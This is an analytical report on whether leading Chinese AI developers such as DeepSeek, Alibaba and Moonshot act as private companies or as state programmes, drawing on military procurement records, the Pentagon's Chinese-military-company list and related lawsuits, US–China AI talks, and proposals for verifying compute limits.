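Military use of an open model is the easiest connection to show, but outsiders can learn the least from it about the developer. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions including the army's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot on Meta's open-weight model Llama. Meta's licence terms forbid military use, the company said it had not authorised the work, and nobody concluded that it was helping the Chinese army. DeepSeek's MIT licence doesn't forbid military use, so the army can download the models without breaking any terms or telling DeepSeek.

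The claim about compulsion is also easy to support, but it is true of almost every company in China. Besides the National Intelligence Law, a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the authorities requisition civilian resources in an emergency. Because these laws apply so broadly, they do not help identify which AI developers already do military work.

### What the army's procurement records show

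McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services that the army published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used language models to find and label the notices and checked a subset by hand. Their broad definition of AI covers drones, simulators and logistics systems as well as language models. They then classified the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts.

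| Type of supplier | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Private companies | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The number of contracts won by state-owned enterprises is estimated from the average value of those contracts and the share of notices that give no price. On these figures, private companies won almost half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money.

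"Private" here means only that a company reports no state ownership. The most successful private supplier was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, the speech-recognition company in which China Mobile has a large stake. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the private suppliers almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

The Chinese army was already buying AI from many private companies in 2020, although a later study describes these suppliers as an emerging class. A CSET study of 343 AI contracts from that year found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies, many of them founded after 2010.

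The sums are small by the standards of leading AI developers. The notices that gave a price total $535.5 million over the two years, while MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026. Contracts of this size could keep a specialist drone company in business but would make little difference to Alibaba or DeepSeek. These companies therefore have little financial reason to seek army contracts, unless the classified ones are much larger.

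The study ends a month before DeepSeek released R1, so it can't show how the army has used the company's best-known models. In October 2025 Reuters published an investigation, based on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, that found DeepSeek mentioned in a dozen army tenders from that year and Alibaba's Qwen in only one. It also described a patent application from Beihang University, one of the seven universities that MIIT oversees, for using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models.

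These records show that the army and its suppliers want to use DeepSeek's models, but they rarely show that DeepSeek is involved. 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan with clearance for classified projects, has won some of the army's largest contracts for installing the models. A company like this can download the weights, install them on the army's own servers and charge for the work without contacting DeepSeek. 100 Trust was later banned from military procurement for a year for submitting false documents with a bid.

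Procurement records have other limits as well:

- They leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important ones.
- A tender describes what an army unit wants, and a patent application describes an idea. Neither proves that anyone built the system.
- Counts of how often a model appears can include several documents about the same project.
- Some records are missing. McFaul and colleagues lack a set of contracts from early 2023, and some tenders have since disappeared from public view, so other researchers can't check them.

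The missing records make it risky to infer anything from a decline in notices. If mentions of DeepSeek fell next year, the army might have lost interest in its models or stopped publishing the tenders.

### The official claims about DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu

The State Department official who accused DeepSeek of using shell companies to obtain chips also told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that this support went beyond letting them use its open models, that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the army and related organisations, and that it had provided technology services to the army's research institutions. Reuters could not verify the claims.

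The 150 mentions support only the claim that the army uses DeepSeek's models. Reuters later found a smaller number, which is consistent with the official's count because that count also included the army's suppliers. The services the official described would be much better evidence that DeepSeek knowingly helped the army. But the official didn't name an institution, a date or a contract, and no award notice naming DeepSeek as the seller has become public. It is quite possible that DeepSeek's engineers have helped some military researchers, as they would other large users, but the public evidence doesn't show that they have.

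The accusation against Alibaba is more specific and more serious. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo, based partly on declassified intelligence, that accused Alibaba of supporting Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. According to the memo, Alibaba gave the authorities and the army access to customer data, including IP addresses and payment records, and employees passed on "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker. The Financial Times could not verify these claims either. Alibaba called them completely false and suggested that somebody had leaked the memo to damage a trade agreement between the two countries.

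Even if the memo is right that Alibaba knowingly helps the army with hacking, this would not show that the army directs Qwen. The alleged help came from the cloud business and its security staff, and the newspaper's account doesn't mention model training. If accurate, the memo reveals a lot about the safety of data on Alibaba's servers but very little about whether Alibaba is racing to build stronger models.

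Zhipu's case came earlier and has the least public detail. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying that they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It did not identify a weapon, a contract or an army unit. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. The listing is evidence that several government departments considered Zhipu a risk, but outsiders can't tell which of the four claims they had in mind.

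### The Section 1260H list

The best-known official label is "Chinese military company". Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of such companies every year. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that the June 2026 update expanded the list from 134 entities to 188 and added Alibaba and Baidu. Tencent had been on it since January 2025.

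The Pentagon gives its reasons in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). A company qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It operates directly or indirectly in the United States.
2. It provides commercial services, or it manufactures, produces or exports goods.
3. It has a link to certain parts of the Chinese state, or it is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base".

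The link to the state can be ownership, control or mere affiliation, and the state here includes civilian bodies such as MIIT as well as the army. A company can count as a contributor because it is affiliated with MIIT, has an address in a military-civil fusion zone, or has won a government award for innovative manufacturers. The Pentagon has used these grounds to list makers of solar panels and electric cars as Chinese military companies. John McEntee, a former White House official who lobbies for Tencent, told Mint that by this logic Ford and General Motors would be American military companies.

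DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are not on the list, although Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to add DeepSeek. Their absence doesn't show that they have no military ties. The Pentagon may have found none, or it may have decided that they do too little business in the United States to qualify.

Alibaba's two-sentence entry lists the company as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the agency that holds the central government's shares in state-owned enterprises, and as a contributor because of its affiliation with MIIT. Baidu's entry gives the same two grounds. Neither entry explains what the affiliations consist of or mentions any work for the army.

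Alibaba sued the Pentagon in San Jose, California, later that month. In its complaint, quoted in AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), Alibaba denies any relationship with SASAC and says it holds no military certification or licence. It also argues that "a regulator is not an affiliate", since every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with MIIT's rules.

In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used on servers all over the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. Chinese rules also required a report to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, but MIIT learned of the flaw from others. It suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats because the engineer had told the foreign maintainers first. The partnership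 might count as affiliation with the ministry under a loose definition, but the engineer's decision suggests that staff did not routinely put the state's interests ahead of ordinary professional practice.

### The version withdrawn in February

The Pentagon had already published an update on 13 February 2026 and withdrawn it the same day. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compared that update with the June version and found them almost identical, except that the February version removed the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC from the list, while the June version kept them on it.

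A Pentagon spokesperson said the department had taken the list down to review it, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that a senior White House official had called the Pentagon to complain. Security officials worried that removing the chipmakers from the list before Donald Trump's meeting with Xi would look like a concession and would hurt their American and South Korean competitors.

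CXMT's links to the Chinese state are unlikely to have changed much between February and June. If Bloomberg is right, the Pentagon changed its decision mainly because of diplomacy and trade. Politics can therefore affect whether a company is on the list, and could also have delayed or hastened Alibaba's listing.

### How the court challenges have fared

The courts have been fairly sympathetic to companies that challenge the label, but winning a ruling doesn't always get a company off the list.

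| Company | Result in court | Position on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (phones) | Won an injunction in March 2021 against an earlier version of the list | Removed two months later |
| AMEC (chipmaking equipment) | Sued in 2024 | Removed the same year |
| DJI (drones) | Lost in 2025; partly won on appeal in August 2026 | Still listed |
| Hesai (laser sensors for cars) | Lost in 2025; won on appeal in August 2026 | Still listed |
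| WuXi AppTec (drug research) | Won an injunction in August 2026 | The Pentagon can't enforce the label for now |
| Alibaba | Won an injunction in October 2026 on lobbying only | Still listed |

WuXi's case is the clearest sign that the Pentagon's stated reasons can be wrong. In its June notice, the Pentagon described WuXi as indirectly owned by SASAC and indirectly affiliated with both the army and the arms-industry agency, which are stronger claims than it made against Alibaba. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that on 7 August a federal judge in Washington found that WuXi would probably win its case and that all three reasons were factually deficient. The ruling was preliminary, so the Pentagon could still produce better evidence.

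DJI's case is closer to Alibaba's because it involves the "contributor" route. DJI says in Tom's Hardware's *DJI fervently rejects Chinese military company designation following court ruling* that the judge in 2025 found no basis for the claim that it was affiliated with MIIT, but upheld the listing on other grounds. The Pentagon repeated the MIIT claim in its June 2026 notice. It may have found new evidence since January 2025, the date of the listing that DJI challenged.

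The appeals court rejected three of DJI's four arguments (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). On the fourth, it ruled that the lower court was wrong to rely only on unclassified records when it found that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The judges said there was "no publicly stated rationale" for this part of the Pentagon's decision, according to Chinese state media quoted in *US court orders review of Pentagon decision to blacklist Chinese drone maker* (Mahmud, 2026). Alibaba's entry has the same gap, since it names an affiliation but doesn't describe any contribution.

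Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai because the Pentagon had listed the company without warning it, showing it the evidence or letting it respond. Judge Garcia (2026), writing for the court, reversed the earlier decision, which had favoured the Pentagon. According to Hesai's statement, printed in Global Times' *Hesai wins a legal challenge to DOD’s ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026), the Pentagon must now give the company the unclassified evidence and hear its answer before making a new decision. If other companies also receive the evidence against them, some of it will probably become public through later lawsuits.

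Alibaba may find it harder to use Hesai's argument. It says it spent months giving the Pentagon evidence and answering questions, so it had some chance to respond, though it says the department never replied (Hindustan Times, *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist*). The ruling, from an appeals court in Washington, also does not bind the court in California.

Alibaba has so far won only on lobbying. A rule in force since 30 June 2026 bars the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed company, and many lobbyists dropped Alibaba as a result. On 26 October the judge in San Jose blocked the government from applying the rule to Alibaba's lobbyists. Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) reports that the judge wants to examine the Pentagon's records before ruling on the listing itself.

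### What a listing proves

A listing proves that the Pentagon decided a company met the legal test. The test is so broad that a company can meet it without having sold anything to the army. Fewer than a third of the roughly 80 main entries in the June notice mention the army.

The Pentagon's entries are equally unreliable for showing that a company has no military ties. AVIC builds China's fighter jets, but its entry cites only SASAC and the arms-industry agency. The entry for the state shipbuilder, which makes warships, cites only SASAC's ownership. The Pentagon seems to record only enough evidence to satisfy the law, and it may also have left out classified evidence, so the lack of any mention of the army in Alibaba's entry is very weak evidence that the company has no military ties.

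The listing is probably a reason to be slightly more suspicious of Alibaba, since officials with access to intelligence chose to add the company. The White House memo is stronger evidence because it describes particular acts, even though it reached the press anonymously. If the court in San Jose makes the Pentagon's unclassified records public, they may show whether the department relied on anything like the memo or only on Alibaba's dealings with its regulator.

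### American laboratories also have military customers

Even a proven contract with the army would not make a developer a state programme. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and all four companies kept their own owners, goals and commercial customers. The combined maximum of $800 million is more than the total for all the priced Chinese notices in the CSET study, though that total leaves out secret work.

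The American government can also compel companies to help it. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require them to put defence orders first. But American companies can contest such demands in public. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court. Outsiders learned more about Anthropic's independence from the dispute than from the contract. If Alibaba or DeepSeek has ever refused a request from the PLA, it would have had good reason not to disclose it.

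## Whether to treat them as companies or as state programmes

People who have read the same share registers, tenders and accusations disagree about how to classify DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Some consider them effectively state programmes. Others consider them ordinary companies under an intrusive government, or a mixture that neither label fits. They disagree more about what to infer from the state's powers than about the facts.

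### State programmes in effect

In proposals sent to the White House in March 2025 for its AI plans, OpenAI's head of global affairs called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" (Lehane, 2025). He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to alter its models to cause harm, and compared the risk to that of using Huawei's equipment.

The passage mixes claims about the present with a claim about what could happen. It cites no subsidy or order, and DeepSeek had not yet taken any outside money. The warning that the state could compel a company is much better supported, because it depends only on the laws and the lack of courts that would protect a company from the security services. American officials have often reasoned this way. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told senators in 2023 that the Chinese government ultimately controlled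 TikTok, but he did not claim that it ran the company from day to day.

Supporters of treating the companies as state programmes can also explain why outsiders see so few orders. Managers who know what officials want will often do it without being asked, and secrecy laws would hide most of the orders that officials do give. These supporters also think mistakenly trusting a state programme is worse than mistakenly distrusting a private company.

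The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of researchers at Georgia Tech, accused OpenAI of playing "the geopolitical card" against a competitor, as others had done against Huawei and TikTok. OpenAI's motive doesn't make its claim false, but the argument from legal compulsion is too broad. The same laws apply to every company in China, including the luggage maker that invested in DeepSeek, so they don't by themselves make a firm a state programme.

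One reply is that officials don't treat all companies alike. They require some AI researchers to get approval for foreign trips, and presumably don't require this of people who design ordinary consumer goods. This is a good reply, but it relies much more on how the state treats particular firms than on the general laws.

### Companies with an intrusive government

The economist Nicholas Lardy argued in *Markets over Mao* (2014) that private firms had produced most of China's growth and that foreigners overestimated the state's role. By 2019 he was warning that the state had begun to take resources back. Cheng and Lim found that the state is usually an investor without control, which supports a view of the large AI companies similar to Lardy's earlier one.

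Those who treat the developers as companies rely mainly on their behaviour. Commercial interests explain why the developers undercut each other's prices, hire each other's researchers and charge more when demand is high. At DeepSeek, founder Liang Wenfeng's ambitions seem to matter more than profit. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cites a source who heard Liang tell investors that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. A ministry directing the work would probably also have asked for practical applications.

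Nearly all of this evidence comes from years when the government had little reason to interfere. Jack Ma gave up control of Ant Group in January 2023, just over two years after regulators stopped its share sale, so a founder's control may last only as long as officials tolerate it.

Regulators stopped Ant from selling shares and made it restructure, but they didn't take over the design of its products. Moonshot's experience in 2026 was similar. It asked the securities regulator to let it keep its offshore structure, then gave up when a waiver looked unlikely, according to TNW's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. The state therefore influenced who could own Moonshot and through what kind of company, but there is no sign that it decided what Kimi K3 should be.

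### The theory of the Chinese firm

Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, law professors in the United States, argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership reveals little about a Chinese firm's autonomy. In the usual theory of the firm, owners are in control because they can replace the managers and keep the profits. Milhaupt and Zheng found that state-owned firms and large private ones were much alike in four areas where ownership ought to matter: access to markets, subsidies, closeness to officials, and carrying out government policy. Their explanation is that a firm grows large in China by staying on good terms with officials, whoever owns it.

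Their argument also applies to state-owned firms, which the state controls less than its shareholdings suggest. The Communist Party, not the agency that holds the state's shares, appoints the heads of about fifty of the largest state-owned enterprises. Many of these executives rank as deputy ministers, so the agency's officials may find it hard to give them orders.

By this test, DeepSeek moved closer to the state well before it sold any shares. It has to register its chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. Liang attended meetings with the premier, Li Qiang, in January 2025 and with Xi Jinping the next month. DeepSeek has also helped Huawei improve its chips. There is little public evidence about subsidies.

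Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai, who study Chinese politics, think the system has since changed into what they call "party-state capitalism". The leadership still wants growth, but it puts the party's survival and national security first, and pursues them through party organisations in private firms, small state shareholdings and pressure on companies to show political loyalty. In a 2022 article in *International Security*, they added that foreign governments that can't tell private firms from state ones restrict both, which makes Beijing feel threatened and tighten its control further.

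Treating a Chinese AI developer as a state programme could help turn it into one, and this may already be happening. American rules have restricted investment in advanced Chinese AI since January 2025, and in April 2026 Chinese agencies told several developers not to accept American money without clearance. Both steps make the developers more dependent on Chinese investors, many of which are state-owned.

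The theory that every large Chinese firm is a hybrid makes a useful prediction: the state's role will vary more between types of decision than between firms. Officials decide which models the public may use, where a developer may list its shares and whether some of its staff may travel. As far as outsiders can tell, managers decide prices, salaries, model designs and most releases. This fits the evidence on the three developers better than treating them simply as companies or as state programmes. Political ties may be weak evidence of state control, because officials like to meet founders who are already famous.

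### From "could direct" to "does direct"

Many people go from "the state could direct this firm" to "the state does direct it" without noticing the step. Suppose, as an invented example, that the state could direct all of China's technology companies but directs the research of only 5% of them. Learning that it could direct DeepSeek would leave the probability at 5%. Learning that officials screen DeepSeek's investors and approve its engineers' trips should raise it, because they do this to few companies. If they did so to 80% of the companies they direct and to 10% of the others, the probability would rise to

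(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

The state's power to stop a company from doing something also doesn't show that it manages the company's research, which is harder to do. An official can see whether a company has cancelled a share sale, but can't easily tell whether DeepSeek's engineers chose the best design for their next model, and a bad order could ruin the work that made the company valuable. During the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies, regulators acted publicly and mostly told companies what to stop doing. They banned profit-making tutoring in core school subjects, limited children to three hours of online games a week and had the ride-hailing app Didi removed from app stores.

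Chip purchases may be an area where officials do direct the developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. Developers short of computing power would normally buy whatever chips they legally could, so government pressure seems to be working, although the conditions of American licences may also have deterred buyers.

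For some decisions, the state's power over a company matters even if the state rarely uses it. An intelligence agency needs only one order to copy a company's user data, even if the company is otherwise independent. The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in January 2025, when it upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. The government had not shown that China had obtained Americans' data through ByteDance, but the Court thought it reasonable to infer that China might.

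China's leaders would have much more reason to use this power in a war, or if they concluded that AI would decide the military balance. In late 1942 the US Army asked DuPont, a chemical company, to build and run the plutonium plant at Hanford. DuPont accepted for a fee of one dollar, and most of the workers didn't know what they were making. DuPont's owners and board hadn't changed, so someone watching only those would have missed its most important work.

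How much weight an observer should give the state's power to take over a company depends on how long the observer's decision has to last. If the chance of a takeover is 3% a year, it hardly affects how to interpret next month's release. Over ten years the chance is about 26%, which anyone designing a treaty would have to take seriously.

### Whether Beijing has a central project

The companies could also be contractors for a central Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" American programme to reach AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had given hardly any evidence that China was racing towards AGI.

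There is some evidence of official interest in general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for the development of *tongyong* AI, which can mean either "general" or "general-purpose" AI. The government also funds the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, argue that Beijing supports several routes to general AI, including some modelled on the brain, and that people who follow only language models will miss the others. The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, proposed in 2023 that China pursue general AI as it had pursued the atomic bomb and its first satellite. He would have had little reason to propose this if he had known that a project like that was already under way.

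On the other side, the government's largest public plan, "AI Plus" of August 2025, is about using AI throughout the economy. It set targets of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and did not mention a race to AGI. The many rival developers also duplicate each other's work, which a single project would try to avoid while chips are scarce.

China seems to have a secret state programme for chipmaking. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the lithography machine needed for the most advanced chips. Huawei coordinated companies and institutes across the country, and some recruits worked under false names. So the state can hide a large technical programme for years, though people involved in this one eventually talked to reporters. Nobody has published a comparable account of a central AGI project.

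The public evidence fits a broad industrial policy better than a central project, but that evidence is only moderately strong. A project in its first year, with a few hundred researchers and chips borrowed from state laboratories, could easily have escaped notice.

### The five questions applied to three developers

The table applies the five questions about observability to each developer. The word in brackets is the confidence that the evidence justifies.

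| Question | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the compute stock? | Tens of thousands of H100-equivalents (low) | Probably the largest of the three, number unknown (medium) | Mostly rented, perhaps 20,000 H200s (low) |
| How large was the largest training run? | About 10^25 FLOP, for V4-Pro (medium) | About 5 × 10^24 FLOP or more (low) | Over 3 × 10^24 FLOP; Kimi K3's total unknown (low) |
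| Who sets the goals? | Liang Wenfeng (high) | Senior managers, mainly for profit (high) | Yang Zhilin, with pressure from investors (medium) |
| Who can give orders? | Liang, but officials can overrule him (high) | Senior managers, but officials can overrule them (high) | Probably Yang, but officials can overrule him (medium) |
| What safety work does it do? | Some tests published for R1, none listed for V4 (low) | Publishes safety filters; other work unclear (low) | Some tests published for Kimi K2; other work unclear (low) |

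The conclusions about goals and orders suggest that these are companies under a state that can overrule them, but they don't show whether anyone is racing. An observer can be fairly sure that DeepSeek follows Liang's wishes without knowing how many chips he has or what test result would make him delay a model.

### How the purpose changes the answer

Someone trying to explain why a model is late should usually start by treating the developer as a company. Chip shortages and failed training runs are common, and outsiders can look for signs of them, whereas a hidden state plan would fit any delay.

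A hospital deciding whether to send patient records to DeepSeek's servers should care mainly about the state's power, because Chinese agencies could obtain the records however independent Liang is. Running the open weights on its own computers would remove that problem. The hospital would still need to test the model, because someone could have altered it before its release, which is Lehane's other worry.

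Export licensing officials need to know who will use the chips, and classifying the buyer as a company or a state programme isn't enough to establish that. A private company can resell chips or rent them to the army, and a state-owned one may use them only to process phone bills. Records of contracts and payments are better evidence of who will use the chips than records of ownership.

### Who could promise to slow down

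A company that promised to slow its own work would lose customers and researchers to its rivals, so it would want them to promise the same. But China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, with some exemptions for the public interest. Companies would therefore probably want official approval before agreeing to slow down together.

Chinese companies have already made weaker promises. In December 2024 seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about risks. The promises were described as voluntary but had official help, since a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs much of the alliance's work.

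Zhipu also signed international commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. The Seoul text is stronger because signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep severe risks below limits set in advance. They also promised to publish those limits. In December 2025, the American testing organisation METR counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind, none of them Chinese. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a detailed framework that July, but it can't bind the companies.

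The government could make a stronger promise to slow down than any single company could, because it has power over all the developers. It could refuse to register new models, restrict electricity or chip supplies, and order developers to stop large training runs. A slowdown would require this power to stop companies, even though the power is only weak evidence that the state runs their research. The government would still have to find unregistered research and overrule local officials who want their favoured AI companies to grow.

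### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent held a new dialogue during trade talks in New York in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted by 华尔街见闻. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

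The American and Chinese announcements of the talks are nearly identical in substance, judging by the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

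Bessent has suggested topics that include AI agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". American officials could learn something from such an exchange about safety testing in China, which is among the hardest things to learn about from outside, but they would not learn whether a particular developer follows those practices.

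A week after the speech, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The technology analyst Paul Triolo argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on.

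China already has part of a system for reporting AI incidents. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. That rule might lead to a report if a Chinese AI agent broke into an American website, but probably not if a model behaved dangerously in a laboratory without damaging any network. American rules are also patchy. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but no general federal law does.

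Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. The agreement is not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control was stronger in one respect, because it appeared in both sides' written summaries.

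The Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In his speech to the regional summit that day, Trump rejected global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's position may be sincere, but it also suits a country that is behind in AI and would lose less from a slowdown.

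The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, it was unclear from public reports whether it had taken place. The announced agenda covers warnings and testing methods, but not inspections of data centres or limits on training. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told an audience in Washington that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

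### Who could check

Foreign inspectors can't enter a Chinese data centre without the government's permission, even if its owner invites them. The owner could break China's data, secrecy or counter-espionage laws by giving them the records they need. Verifying a private deal between DeepSeek and an American laboratory would therefore require the Chinese government's consent. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore are easier to check, but a developer could do its largest runs in China.

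China has consented to such inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1997. International inspectors have since visited Chinese sites hundreds of times, including commercial chemical plants. The companies report to a national authority, which reports to the inspectors and arranges their access. A similar arrangement could work for AI, and it would not matter much whether the developer was a company or a state programme.

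Researchers have published several ideas for what the inspectors would do. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each AI chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would test a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the record.

The sample could be fairly small. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips and uses 2,000 of them, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, for a forbidden run. If testing any of those 2,000 would expose the run, then 150 random tests would find it with a probability of

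1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

The method doesn't work for chips that the developer never declared. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by as much as 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so inspectors would have little idea whether a Chinese declaration was complete. Developers would also be reluctant to declare smuggled chips, since that would mean admitting how they got them. An agreement would probably have to rule out punishment for honest declarations, which American officials who have spent years pursuing smugglers might find hard to accept.

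In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six partly independent ways to check compliance, so that the whole system need not fail if one of them does. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower protection. They warn that much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against someone determined to cheat. Whistleblowing would be unusually dangerous for an engineer in China, who might need official permission to leave the country.

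In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of all but very small groups of chips. Training DeepSeek's V3 in 2024 took about three times that much compute, so the treaty would require Chinese developers to stop work they do routinely. Only the Chinese government could accept such terms, and it would presumably do so only if the United States did too.

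### Signs that a company was becoming a state programme

A state takeover might begin without a public order, so outsiders would have to notice changes in how a developer behaves. Most of these changes would also have an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | Ordinary explanation to rule out first |
|---|---|
| The founder leaves and an official or state-company manager takes over | Illness, a dispute with investors or a better offer |
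| A state investor gains a veto over research or appointments | Normal protection for a large investor |
| The developer abandons its listing but keeps spending more | A weak stock market and a private funding round |
| Researchers stop moving to rival companies | Better pay or valuable employee shares |
| Rivals pool their chips or merge their research teams | A commercial merger or a cloud contract |
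| The developer stops serving paying customers although demand is strong | A shortage of chips |
| Papers and open weights stop appearing | A decision to protect trade secrets |

Several developers changing course at the same time would be better evidence of state direction than one doing so. If three companies each had an independent 20% chance of ending their open releases in a given half-year for their own reasons, the chance of all three doing so in that half-year would be 0.8%. The true chance is higher because the companies copy each other and face the same market. An observer should therefore look for a combination of changes that commercial motives explain poorly, such as three rivals that stop publishing, share their chips and keep hiring while their revenue falls.

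Staff changes would probably be the most informative sign of a secret project. Such a project needs good researchers, who would have to leave their jobs, stop publishing and perhaps move to another city, and their former colleagues would notice. In 1942, Soviet physicists correctly inferred a secret project from similar gaps in published research. Outsiders could list the main authors on DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot papers and check every few months where they work and whether they still publish.

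As of December 2026, the signs are mixed. Officials control some researchers' travel, state-linked investors supplied over a quarter of DeepSeek's second funding round, and regulators have reportedly paused share offerings. But researchers still move between rivals, the developers still compete on price, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still plan to sell shares to the public. If regulators lifted the pause for other technology companies but not for these two, that would be good reason to suspect that the state wanted to keep their accounts private.
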